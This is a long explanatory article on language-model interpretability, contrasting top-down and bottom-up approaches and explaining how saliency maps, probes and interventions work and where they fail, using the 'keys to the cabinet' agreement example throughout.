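# Top-down and bottom-up explanations of language models, and the limits of saliency maps and probing

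## Two places to start, and what an explanation has to show

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes a probability for every word or word-piece that could come next. Its makers can inspect every number inside it, but they did not write the procedure by which those numbers produce an answer. Training produced that procedure, without documentation. Interpretability is the field that tries to recover such procedures and state them in terms people can follow.

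Researchers who work top-down start from a behaviour, or from a human concept such as honesty or grammatical number, and look for the representations inside the language model that account for it. Those who work bottom-up start from the smallest parts of the network and combine them until the combination accounts for a behaviour. In practice, bottom-up work means mechanistic interpretability, which *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (Rai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) compares to turning a compiled program back into readable source code.

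Saliency maps and probes are two of the most common techniques, and both usually count as top-down. A saliency map gives each piece of the input a score meant to show how much it mattered to one output. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict some property from a model's internal numbers while the model stays fixed. Results from both are easy to overinterpret. A network may contain information that it doesn't use, and even evidence that it uses the information doesn't explain how the computation works.

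### Inside a language model

Text enters as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A lookup table turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and the vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention block and a feed-forward block (also MLP, for multilayer perceptron), and each block adds its result to the token's vector. Rai and colleagues write this, for one token at layer *l*, as

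*h*ₗ = *h*ₗ₋₁ + *a*ₗ + *f*ₗ

where *h* is the token's vector, *a* the attention output and *f* the feed-forward output. Researchers call the running sum *h* the residual stream.

Only attention moves information between token positions. At each position, an attention head computes weights over that position and the earlier ones, then outputs a weighted sum of vectors derived from those positions. Each layer has many heads running in parallel. The feed-forward block processes each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to each resulting number, and multiplies by another matrix to return to the original width. The numbers between the two multiplications are the neurons.

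Activations are the numbers a network computes at one layer and one position for a given input. They change with the input, while the weights stay fixed after training. A representation is a pattern in the activations that stands for some property of the input or the task. The candidate pattern is often a direction, which is a fixed vector in the space of activations.

After the last layer, a final matrix turns the residual stream at the last position into one score, called a logit, for each vocabulary item. The model exponentiates and normalises the logits to get probabilities, so a token whose logit is *d* higher than another's is *e*^*d* times as probable. A gradient is the rate at which a chosen output changes as one number in the network changes. Many methods rely on gradients because a single backward pass computes them for all inputs and activations. Gradients only describe the effect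 of very small changes, and a large change, such as deleting a word, can have quite a different effect.

### "The keys to the cabinet"

A small grammatical task is enough to compare the methods. A model receives "The keys to the cabinet" and has to continue with "are" or "is". The correct word is "are", because the head of the subject is "keys", but the noun right before the verb, "cabinet", is singular. Linguists call an intervening noun of the opposite number an attractor. The fragment comes from *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies* (Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg, 2016), a paper on an older kind of network that processes words one after another.

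The usual test, described in the review *Syntactic Structure from Deep Learning* (2020), compares the probabilities a model gives to the singular and the plural verb after the same prefix. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) run tests of this family on Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model from Meta. They reduce the behaviour to one number, the logit difference, which here is the logit of "are" minus the logit of "is". If the logits were 14 and 12, the difference would be 2, and "are" would be about seven times as probable as "is". They also pair each input with a counterfactual that reverses the right answer. For this example, the counterfactual would be "The key to the cabinet".

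A saliency map would give a score to each of the five words. A probe might try to predict, from the activations at "cabinet", whether the subject is plural. Someone working bottom-up would look for the heads and neurons that turn a plural noun near the start into a higher score for "are" at the end. The model predicts the next word at the position of "cabinet", so some attention head must move the information that "keys" is plural to that position.

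### What counts as top-down

Much of the current usage of "top-down" and "bottom-up" goes back to *Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2023), whose method finds directions for concepts such as honesty and pushes activations along them. In that paper, top-down work studies representations, meaning activity across whole populations of neurons, while bottom-up work studies neurons and circuits (sets of connected components that together carry out one task). Its table of contrasts associates top-down work with decomposition, "big chunk", psychology and functional explanations, and bottom-up work with composition, "small chunk", neurobiology and mechanistic explanations. *Mechanistic Decoding of Cognitive Constructs in Large Language Models* (2026) sorts methods in the same way, with single-neuron analysis and sparse autoencoders on the bottom-up side. Sparse autoencoders are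 separate networks that rewrite activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary.

In *UniCog*, Liu, Long and colleagues (2026) emphasise the starting point of top-down work, which they say begins with observable behaviour and seeks explanations at the level of representations. They count saliency maps and probing as examples. In *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience*, Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues (2024) use "top-down" for work that maps predefined human concepts and operations onto model components. By that definition, searching for the neurons behind a concept chosen in advance is top-down, even though it studies individual neurons. They add that the name "mechanistic interpretability" may be confusing, since top-down and bottom-up research both study mechanisms.

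These criteria can conflict when applied to real studies. Arora and colleagues start from a behaviour that linguists had already described and end with a list of neurons, so their study is bottom-up by its unit and arguably top-down by its starting point. Rai and colleagues concede that the boundary is often blurry, and they define mechanistic interpretability broadly enough to include any description of a model's internals, which would include probing. The survey *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025) similarly concedes that activation patching, a standard mechanistic technique that replaces chosen activations with ones from another run, can count as a very fine-grained form of representation engineering.

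Saliency maps fit worst because they link input tokens to an output without identifying any internal representation. Even when the scores are computed from gradients through every layer, they describe only the input. Zou and colleagues discuss saliency maps under a separate heading and say they offer "limited insight into the internal representations of networks". Davies and Khakzar (2024), in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, class them with behaviourism, the school of psychology that explained behaviour by stimulus and response, without mental states. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) puts feature attribution, the family that includes saliency maps, in a separate category from probing, mechanistic work and natural-language explanations. According to Rai and colleagues, researchers coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" to distinguish their field from saliency methods.

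In AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), Hendrycks and Hiscott list saliency maps among the failures of mechanistic interpretability and use that list to argue for top-down research. Hendrycks also co-wrote *Representation Engineering*, which distinguishes saliency maps from mechanistic interpretability. Under Liu and colleagues' scheme, the same failures would count against top-down research. The poor record of saliency maps, whatever its extent, is therefore weak evidence about either approach.

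Another scheme often gets mixed up with this one. The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels at which one can explain an information-processing system, and Davies and Khakzar summarise them as follows:

- **Computational theory:** which transformation from inputs to outputs the system performs. In the example, the verb takes the number of the subject's head noun.
- **Representations and algorithms:** how the system represents its inputs and outputs, and which steps lead from one to the other. A model might mark "keys" as plural, carry the mark to the last position and raise the score of the matching verb.
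- **Implementation:** how a physical or software medium realises those steps, which here means particular heads, neurons and weights.

Zou and colleagues give both top-down and bottom-up work an algorithmic and an implementational level, so the two approaches do not correspond to upper and lower levels. For mechanistic interpretability, which is bottom-up, the algorithmic level consists of connections between nodes, implemented by neurons and circuits. For their own top-down approach, it consists of representational spaces, implemented by the activity of populations of neurons. Davies and Khakzar instead split the middle, algorithmic level in two. Semantic interpretation aims to identify which properties a network represents, and algorithmic interpretation aims to identify which operations it performs on them. Probing belongs to semantic interpretation and the search for circuits to algorithmic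 interpretation. This division is more informative about what each method can deliver than the terms "top" and "bottom" are.

### Same answers, different procedures

Even if a model got "The keys to the cabinet" and every other item on a test right, its answers wouldn't tell us which algorithm it uses. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) formally distinguishes the function from strings to scores, which fully describes what a model does, from the process that computes it, which we need for interpretability.

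Two different procedures can choose the same verb across many fragments. The first-noun rule finds the first noun in the fragment and copies its number. The subject rule works out the grammar, finds the head of the coming verb's subject, and copies its number. Both give "are" for "The keys" and "The keys to the cabinet", and "is" for "The key to the cabinets". They would agree on every fragment of this shape, even in a test of ten thousand. The attractor "cabinet" rules out a cruder procedure that copies the number of the nearest noun, but it doesn't distinguish these two rules. Linzen and colleagues built a pattern for another purpose that does distinguish them. In "The toys of the boy", the next verb agrees with "toys". If "of" is changed to "that", the next verb agrees with "boy", as in "the toys that the boy likes", and the first-noun rule gets the number wrong.

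Ordinary text rarely contains such cases. Linzen and colleagues trained a network that received only the nouns of each sentence, in order, and it chose correctly between singular and plural for about 95% of verbs in Wikipedia sentences. When the last noun before the verb was an attractor, its error rate rose to between 40% and 46%, depending on which nouns it received. The network that received all the words had an error rate of about 6% on these sentences.

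Models trained in nearly the same way can still learn different procedures. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned 100 copies of the language model BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies differed only in the order of the training examples and the starting weights of the final classifier. All of them scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on the standard test. But their accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2% on pairs that swap subject and object, such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", where the first sentence does not entail the second.

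Some procedures give the same answer on every input, so better test items can't tell them apart. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small networks to add modulo 59, which is clock arithmetic on a dial with 59 hours. The networks generally placed the numbers on circles. Some then added the two angles, a procedure called Clock, which requires multiplication. Others used a procedure called Pizza, which averages the two points and recovers the answer from the direction of the midpoint. Pizza needs only absolute values. On a 12-hour dial, 10 sits at 300° and 3 at 90°. Clock adds these angles to get 390°, which is the same as 30°, or one o'clock. Pizza finds the midpoint, which lies at 15°, and doubling that angle also gives 30°.

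For inputs *a* and *b*, the score of a candidate answer *c* on one circle is

Clock: cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

Pizza: |cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)| · cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

where *w* is a whole multiple of 2π/59. The extra factor in Pizza does not depend on *c*, and on a dial of 59 it never reaches zero. Both formulas therefore rank the same answer first for all 3,481 pairs of inputs, and no list of right and wrong answers could ever separate them.

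We can tell the Pizza and Clock algorithms apart by their output scores, or logits, because only Pizza's depend on the distance between *a* and *b*. When Zhong and colleagues isolated single circles in one of their networks, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in its logits and the Clock formula about 75%. The gradients also differed: those for the two inputs had a similarity of 99% in the Pizza network and 33% in the Clock network.

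McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, dispute that Clock and Pizza are different algorithms in any deep sense. They show that both kinds of network use a modest number of circles with different spacings, that each circle narrows the answer to a set of nearby candidates, and that the right answer is where the sets overlap. Clock and Pizza are then two ways to carry out one plan, much as two programs can run the same search with different data structures. It can be correct to describe them as different algorithms or as the same one, because whether two networks share a mechanism depends on how much detail the description keeps. A claim to have found "the" mechanism should therefore specify its level of detail.

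### Faithful and plausible

Readers can't see the model's real procedure, so an explanation can satisfy them without matching it. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) call an explanation plausible if it convinces people and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its prediction. A saliency map that highlights "keys" is plausible to anyone who knows English grammar, and it would be just as plausible if someone had coloured it in by hand without looking at the model.

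Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a tool that highlights random content words when the model is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. People who use it make better decisions because a sensible-looking map indicates a correct answer, yet none of the maps shows anything true about the model's reasons. They conclude that tests of faithfulness should use neither human ratings of an explanation nor human-made answer keys.

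Jacovi and Goldberg also identify assumptions behind the tests that researchers use. One is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. The Clock and Pizza networks are a counterexample at the level of detail Zhong and colleagues chose. Another is that the parts of an input contribute independently of one another. Many saliency methods rely on this assumption, but it often fails for language. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that any explanation simplifies and so must fail on some input, which makes it more useful to ask how faithful a method is for a given model, task or range of inputs. Researchers still have no agreed measure of faithfulness. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis largely about this problem, reports that they rely on proxies with differing assumptions and that the verdicts vary across tasks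 and models.

### A ladder of claims

Interventions go further than comparing explanations with intuition. A researcher deliberately changes activations or weights and measures the effect on the output. Millière and Buckner (2024) define the underlying idea of causation in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*: X is a direct cause of Y if some possible intervention on X would change Y, or its probability, while everything else stays fixed.

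Zou and colleagues sort the evidence for a representation into four kinds of experiment, which they call correlation, manipulation, termination and recovery. If we add a description of the mechanism as the top level, we get a ranking of claims in which we can place any method's results.

| Claim | What researchers have to show | In the running example |
|---|---|---|
| Decodable | A probe predicts the property from the activations | A probe at "cabinet" tells plural subjects from singular ones |
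| Causally effective | Changing the activations changes the output, compared with a baseline | Pushing the activations towards "singular" lowers the logit difference |
| Necessary | Removing the activity damages the behaviour | Without the number information, the preference for "are" disappears |
| Sufficient | After a complete removal, restoring this activity alone brings the behaviour back | Restoring only the number information restores "are" |
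| Mechanism described | An account of the parts, what each does and how they interact | Which heads carry the number from "keys", and how neurons turn it into a higher score for "are" |

People most often skip the step of showing that decodable information is also causally effective. Millière and Buckner compare a probe to an apparatus that reads the ripples on a pond after someone has thrown in block letters. Good enough equipment could recover the word, even though the pond makes no use of it.

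The middle rungs do not strictly imply one another. If two heads both carry the number of "keys", each may be sufficient for the model to prefer "are" without being necessary. Removal can also be too broad to be informative. Wiping out all activity at the last position would destroy the preference for "are" along with everything else the model computes there, which would reveal nothing specific to number. This is why the baselines are needed and why it helps to pass more than one kind of test.

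Arora and colleagues found a set of about 200 feed-forward neurons that largely accounts for the logit difference. The difference stayed almost intact when they replaced every other feed-forward neuron with its average activation, and almost disappeared when they averaged the chosen neurons instead. These results, averaged over four types of agreement sentence, support the claim that the set is both sufficient and necessary. (They call their sufficiency score "faithfulness", which is narrower and easier to measure than what Jacovi and Goldberg mean by the word.) But the set contains only feed-forward neurons, so it leaves out the attention step that brings the number of "keys" to the verb position. Vilas and colleagues argue more generally that many studies treat locating a component with a causal effect as a mechanistic explanation, while leaving open what operation the component performs.

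Even a full description of a network may not be the only one that fits. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks on simple logical functions, keeping them small enough to enumerate every candidate explanation. Several different circuits reproduced the same behaviour, and a single circuit allowed more than one interpretation. Several algorithms also passed the causal tests that are supposed to show which one a network runs. A description can therefore pass every available intervention test and still be one of several that would. Méloux and colleagues suggest validating explanations against multiple complementary criteria to reduce the number of candidates.

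## How a saliency map is computed for a language model

To compute a saliency map, a researcher needs a model, a prompt and one number that the model produces from the prompt. For "The keys to the cabinet", that number could be the logit of "are", its probability, or the logit difference between "are" and "is". The methods differ in how they calculate each token's share of that number. The scores below for the running example are invented, and they are for the logit difference unless stated otherwise.

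### Gradients

The plain gradient method came to deep networks through image recognition. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, start from a linear classifier, whose score for an image *I* is *w*·*I* + *b*. There, the size of each weight in *w* shows how much the matching pixel matters. A deep network isn't linear, but close to one particular image a linear function approximates it:

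*S*(*I*) ≈ *w*·*I* + *b*, where *w* is the gradient of *S* at that image

A single backward pass gives *w*. Its largest entries mark the pixels that one would have to change least to move the score most.

A word such as "keys" has no numerical value to vary, so for text researchers take the gradient with respect to the token's embedding, the vector that the lookup table supplies. This gives one number for every coordinate of the embedding, often thousands per token, and the user has to reduce them to one score. Simonyan and colleagues, who had only three colour channels per pixel, kept the largest magnitude. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes two common choices for language models. One is a norm of the gradient vector, which measures its overall size. The other is gradient × input, the dot product of the gradient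 and the embedding.

The choice can reverse the ranking. Suppose embeddings had only two coordinates:

| Token | Embedding | Gradient | Norm (sum of absolute values) | Gradient × input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| keys | (2, 1) | (0.9, −0.4) | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| cabinet | (1, 2) | (−1.2, 0.4) | 1.6 | −0.4 |

"Cabinet" matters more than "keys" when scored by the norm. When scored by gradient × input, "keys" pushes the model towards "are" and "cabinet" pushes it weakly towards "is". The norm measures how sensitive the output is to small changes in an embedding, and it has no sign. Gradient × input estimates how much the output would fall if the embedding shrank to zero, assuming the function stayed linear. *Evaluating Saliency Methods for Neural Language Models* (Ding and Koehn, 2021) uses gradient × input for its tests on verb agreement because the norm did much worse in preliminary runs.

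### Saturation and integrated gradients

If the output has levelled off at the current input, the gradient is near zero even for a word that decided the answer. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, illustrate this with a function of one variable:

*f*(*x*) = 1 − ReLU(1 − *x*)

ReLU leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero, so the function rises from 0 to 1 as *x* goes from 0 to 1, and then stays at 1. We can think of *x* as the strength of the plural signal from "keys". At *x* = 2 the output is 1, and without the signal it would be 0, so the signal accounts for the whole output. But the function is flat at *x* = 2, so the gradient is zero, and so is gradient × input.

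Integrated gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues propose, uses gradients from a whole path of inputs. The path is a straight line from a baseline *x*′, which stands for the absence of information, to the real input *x*. The score for coordinate *i* is

IGᵢ(*x*) = (*x*ᵢ − *x*′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂*F*(*x*′ + *α*(*x* − *x*′))/∂*x*ᵢ d*α*

or, in words, the distance travelled times the average gradient along the way. In the example, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second. The average is ½ and the score is 2 × ½ = 1, which is the full change in the output. This holds generally. The scores always add up to *F*(*x*) − *F*(*x*′), a property called completeness.

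In practice, a program replaces the integral with an average over a finite number of points. Five evenly spaced points in the example (0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2) give a score of 0.8, and 25 points give 0.96. Because of completeness, a user can check the approximation by adding up the scores, and use more points if the total is off. Sundararajan and colleagues usually needed 20 to 300 points to get the total within 5% of the correct value, and up to 1,000 for a translation model.

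Sundararajan and colleagues derived integrated gradients from axioms. One axiom, implementation invariance, requires that two networks with the same output for every input get the same map. Integrated gradients satisfies it because it uses only the gradients of the overall function, so it can't distinguish two procedures that compute the same function through different internal steps. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that they have not addressed the logic a network employs or the interactions between its inputs. Their axioms also don't fully settle the choice of method. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) report in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* that later work found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, although other sets of axioms do single out the method within a class of attribution methods.

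Another variant, SmoothGrad, averages the plain gradient over many copies of the input with random noise added. Ding and Koehn show the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients for the same model's prediction of the word "are" after "U.S. companies wanting to expand in Europe". The three methods gave three different maps.

### Choosing a baseline

For an image, the usual baseline is a black picture. For text, Sundararajan and colleagues recommend an embedding of all zeros. This doesn't correspond to any word, but they argue that it works because training tends to give unimportant words small embeddings. Bau Lab's *Week 7*, a course page on attribution, lists padding tokens, mask tokens, the average embedding and random text as other options.

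The baseline determines what the map measures. Suppose the baseline is the counterfactual "The key to the cabinet", which has a logit difference of −3, compared with 2 for the original. Four of the five words are the same in both, so *x*ᵢ − *x*′ᵢ is zero for those words, and so are their scores. "Keys" gets the full change of 5. This map measures the effect of making "key" plural, and it would give "cabinet" a score of zero even if that word strongly influenced the model. With a baseline of zeros, "cabinet" can receive a nonzero score, but that score covers everything the word contributes, not just its grammatical number.

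### Deleting and masking words

A more direct approach, called occlusion, is to remove part of the input and run the model again. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013), Zeiler and Fergus covered parts of an image and recorded how the classifier's output changed. For a language model, a token's score is the output with the full prompt minus the output without that token, which takes one extra run per token.

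Suppose we mask one or both nouns in the running example and get these results:

| Visible nouns | Logit difference |
|---|---|
| neither | 0 |
| "keys" only | 2.5 |
| "cabinet" only | −1 |
| both | 2 |

Occlusion gives "keys" a score of 2 − (−1) = 3 and "cabinet" a score of 2 − 2.5 = −0.5. These add up to 2.5, but revealing both nouns changed the output by only 2. The totals differ because the effect of each noun depends on whether the other is visible. In a more extreme case, two words might carry the same information, and occlusion would give both a score of zero because deleting either one alone changes nothing.

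Shapley values, which come from game theory, deal with this by averaging a token's effect over every order in which the tokens could appear. "Keys" adds 2.5 if it comes first and 3 if it comes after "cabinet", so its value is 2.75. "Cabinet" gets the average of −1 and −0.5, which is −0.75. The total is now exactly 2. For *n* tokens, the value of token *i* is

φᵢ = Σ_S [ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *f*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *f*(*S*) ]

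where *S* runs over all sets of tokens that leave out *i*. Five tokens require 32 masked versions of the prompt, and 30 tokens require more than a billion. SHAP, the best-known family of methods based on Shapley values, therefore relies on approximations.

LIME, a related method, also masks random sets of tokens. It then fits a linear model to the results, giving more weight to versions close to the original, and uses the coefficients as scores. The linear model builds in the assumption Jacovi and Goldberg warned about, that the parts of an input contribute independently.

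Shapley values and integrated gradients both add up to the change in output, but they can divide it differently. Sundararajan and colleagues compare them on the function min(*x*₁, *x*₂), with a baseline of zeros and an input of *x*₁ = 1 and *x*₂ = 3. Integrated gradients gives all the credit to *x*₁, because *x*₁ is smaller throughout the path and so determines the output alone. Shapley values give each input half, because the output stays at zero until both are present. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference for either answer "somewhat subjective". Importance has no single definition that a better algorithm could measure more accurately.

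Deletion also creates strange text such as "The to the cabinet", which is rare in training data, so the model's output may change because the prompt is odd rather than because "keys" is missing. ReAGent, another method on Bau Lab's list, replaces each token with plausible alternatives, but the result depends on the replacement. Changing "keys" to "doors" would probably leave the preference for "are" intact, while changing it to "key" should reverse it.

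### Attention weights

One simple way to compute a saliency map is to treat attention weights as importance scores and average them over all heads and layers. This needs no gradients or extra runs because the model has already computed the weights.

Attention weights are flawed as saliency scores, partly because they ignore the lengths of the vectors they multiply. A weight of 0.2 on a vector of length 5 adds a vector of length 1.0 to a head's output, while a weight of 0.6 on a vector of length 1 adds one of length 0.6. Ferrando and colleagues describe corrected scores that use the length of the weighted vector. Also, after the first layer, the activations at "cabinet" already contain information from "keys", so attention to that position is not simply attention to the word "cabinet". Attention rollout tries to trace this mixture back to the input by multiplying the weight matrices of successive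 layers, with an adjustment for the residual stream.

*AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) points out that neither correction makes the scores specific to an output. The model uses the same attention weights to compute the logits of "are" and "is", so a map made from those weights alone can't explain why one logit is higher.

### Relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, starts with the output and distributes it backwards through the network. Each neuron passes its share, called relevance, to the neurons that feed into it, in proportion to what they contributed. If neuron *j* computes *z*ⱼ = Σᵢ *x*ᵢ*w*ᵢⱼ + *b*ⱼ, the relevance of input *i* is

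*R*ᵢ = Σⱼ (*x*ᵢ*w*ᵢⱼ / *z*ⱼ) × *R*ⱼ

with a tiny constant added to *z*ⱼ to avoid division by zero. For instance, a neuron with relevance 6 might have received contributions of 4 and −1, for a total of 3. It passes back 4/3 × 6 = 8 and −1/3 × 6 = −2, which again add up to 6. Apart from what the bias terms absorb, each layer's total therefore stays equal to the output. Where a function acts on one number at a time, as in a neuron's activation function, its input takes over the relevance unchanged.

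Attention doesn't fit these rules, because a head multiplies attention weights by value vectors, which carry the information it moves, and both depend on the input. Earlier versions of LRP treated the weights as constants, so if a head copied the plural mark from "keys", they assigned relevance to the copied content but not to whatever made the head attend to "keys". Achtibat and colleagues' AttnLRP splits the relevance equally between the two factors. The weights' half continues back through the softmax, the function that turns raw attention scores into weights summing to one. Some relevance is lost at this step, because a softmax produces non-zero weights even when all its inputs are zero, so part of its output can't be attributed to any input.

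In *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025), Arras, Puri and colleagues simplify the calculation of AttnLRP scores by changing how a few operations handle gradients. The model's output stays the same, but ordinary gradient × input now produces the scores in one backward pass. They use this method to explain the logit difference between singular and plural verbs in natural sentences.

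Researchers still disagree about the rules. Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting LRP*, object that existing versions of LRP for transformers ignore positional encoding, the information about where each token stands. Order matters here, since "The cabinet to the keys" contains the same words but requires "is". Sundararajan and colleagues object more generally that LRP can give different maps to two networks that compute the same function. Someone who wants to know how a network computes its answer might welcome some dependence on its internals, but one score per token wouldn't show which internal difference made the maps differ.

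### Why "are", and why "are" rather than "is"

So far the maps have explained a logit difference. Explaining the logit of "are" by itself gives quite a different picture. Suppose both verbs have a logit of 5 at the baseline, and logits of 14 and 12 after the full prompt. Integrated gradients might then give these scores:

| Token | Why "are"? | Why "is"? | Why "are" rather than "is"? |
|---|---|---|---|
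| The | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| keys | 3.0 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| to | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| the | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| cabinet | 4.0 | 4.5 | −0.5 |
| **Total** | **9** | **7** | **2** |

In the map for "are" alone, "cabinet" has the highest score. It raises the logits of both "are" and "is", because a verb can follow a completed noun phrase, and it raises "is" slightly more. A reader who saw only this map might wrongly conclude that the attractor had misled the model. In the contrastive map, the effect common to both verbs cancels, and "keys" accounts for the preference for "are".

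Yin and Neubig developed this approach for language models in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* (2022). A next word has to satisfy grammar, meaning and style at once, so a map for a single word mixes the evidence for all of them. They gave GPT-2 the prompt "Can you stop the dog from", which it continued with "barking". Gradient × input usually gives the highest score to the last word before the prediction, here "from", which calls for a verb ending in "-ing". The map highlighted "dog" when they asked why the model chose "barking" instead of "crying", and "stop" when they asked why it chose "barking" instead of "walking".

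For gradient × input and integrated gradients, the contrastive map is one map minus the other, as in the table. Subtracting the maps doesn't work for a gradient norm, so the user must subtract the two gradient vectors first and then take the norm of the result.

A user who explains the prediction of one word must also choose whether to take the gradient of its logit or of its probability. The slope of a probability *p* with respect to its own logit is *p*(1 − *p*), which is about 0.01 when *p* is 0.99. Gradients of the probability can therefore be tiny when the model is confident, which is another case of saturation. A word's probability also depends on the logits of every other word in the vocabulary. Simonyan and colleagues used unnormalised scores when they generated images to represent a class, because lowering the scores of the other classes is enough to raise the probability of that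 class.

### Long answers

A language model produces an answer one token at a time, and each token has its own map. For short outputs, the maps fit in a grid. Sundararajan and colleagues translated "good morning ladies and gentlemen" into German and applied integrated gradients, which attributed "und" mostly to "and" and "Morgen" mostly to "morning". But a 200-token answer to a 1,000-token prompt has 200,000 scores for the prompt alone, and each map also has to score the answer tokens the model has already written.

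One way to reduce this is to explain only the token where an answer goes wrong. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) did this with AttnLRP for mistakes that small Qwen3 models made on standard benchmarks, including one whose prompts averaged about 12,000 tokens. It compared the first wrong token with an alternative that would have corrected the answer. In one case, the user had asked for a travel itinerary without commas, and the smallest model preferred a comma to "and". The word "commas" in the instruction did not count against the comma in that model, as it should have, though it clearly did in a larger one.

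Tan and colleagues found a suitable pair of tokens in only 17% to 41% of failures, depending on the benchmark. They also had to leave out the marker at the start of the text and other special tokens, which often receive disproportionately large scores. In mathematics, many errors remained unexplained even after they traced relevance through the layers. For example, after writing (1.0175)²⁰ ≈ 1.4, one model gave the next digit as "0" instead of "1", and explaining that error would require following the calculation itself.

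ContextCite explains a whole statement at once and scores sentences of the context instead of tokens. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, proceed as follows:

1. They split the context into sentences and remove a random selection of them, many times over.
2. Each time, they feed the model the same question and the answer up to the chosen statement, and compute the probability *p* of the statement.
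3. They fit a linear model that predicts log(*p*/(1 − *p*)) from which sentences were present. The fit penalises large weights, so most weights become zero.
4. The remaining weights are the scores.

ContextCite is close to LIME, but it uses sentences in place of tokens. A statement usually depends on only a few sentences, so the fit needs few runs of the model. In one example, 32 runs were enough for a context of 98 sentences, while occlusion would have needed 98. When Cohen-Wang and colleagues planted malicious instructions in the context, ContextCite ranked the planted text first more than 95% of the time.

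ContextCite looks for the text that caused the model to write a statement, whereas an ordinary citation should point to text that supports it. If a report says a company lost money and the model writes that it made money, no sentence in the report supports the claim, but ContextCite can still identify the sentence that led to the error. Because of step 2, the original source of a fact may get a low score if the model has already repeated the fact earlier in its answer, since the model can copy it from there.

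Later work on context attribution includes SelfCite, which uses self-supervised training, and AttnTrace, which returns to attention weights to trace answers in long contexts. *MultAttnAttrib* (2026) handles long multimodal documents without training, while *C²-Cite* (2026) has the model generate citations along with its answer. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) examines a problem with any method based on removal. If the model learned a fact in training, it may produce the same statement without the source, so the source gets a score near zero even if it supports the statement word for word.

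## What tests of saliency maps have found

Researchers have to test saliency maps indirectly, because they don't know the model's real procedure and are using the maps to find it. Some destroy what a model has learned and see whether its maps change, and others plant a rule in a model and see whether the maps reveal it. Much of this work used image classifiers, or text models older than today's language models.

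### Randomised networks

If a saliency map explains a trained model, destroying what the model learned should change the map. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues built two tests on this idea. In the first, they replaced the weights of a trained image classifier with random ones, starting at the output layer and working down, and compared the maps with the originals after each step. In the second, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a network until it fitted more than 95% of the shuffled labels. Such a network can only guess on new images, so its maps should differ from those of a network trained on the correct labels.

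The tests used a large photograph classifier, Inception v3, and small networks that classify handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset) or clothes. Some of the methods come from image recognition. Guided backpropagation computes a gradient but sets negative values to zero whenever it passes back through a ReLU. Grad-CAM takes the gradient with respect to the last convolutional layer instead of the pixels, and Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the maps from these two methods.

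| Method | Effect of randomisation on the map |
|---|---|
| Gradient, Grad-CAM | Clear change (pass) |
| Guided backpropagation, Guided Grad-CAM | Almost no change when the weights are random (fail) |
| Integrated gradients, gradient × input | Little visible change, but the signs of the scores are scrambled |

The plain gradient, the simplest method, passed, although people sometimes cite this study as evidence against saliency maps in general. The result in the last row is ambiguous. Both methods there multiply a gradient by the input, so a black pixel, which has value zero, scores zero whatever the weights are, and the outline of a digit stays visible however much the weights are randomised. When Adebayo and colleagues ignored the signs of the scores, the ranking of pixels stayed similar to the original. When they kept the signs, the rank correlation dropped to zero almost as soon as they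 had randomised the top layers. Sundararajan and Taly, two of the inventors of integrated gradients, replied that the method passes if the test uses signed scores. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) counts only two methods as having fully passed, which is accurate if passing also requires the map to look different.

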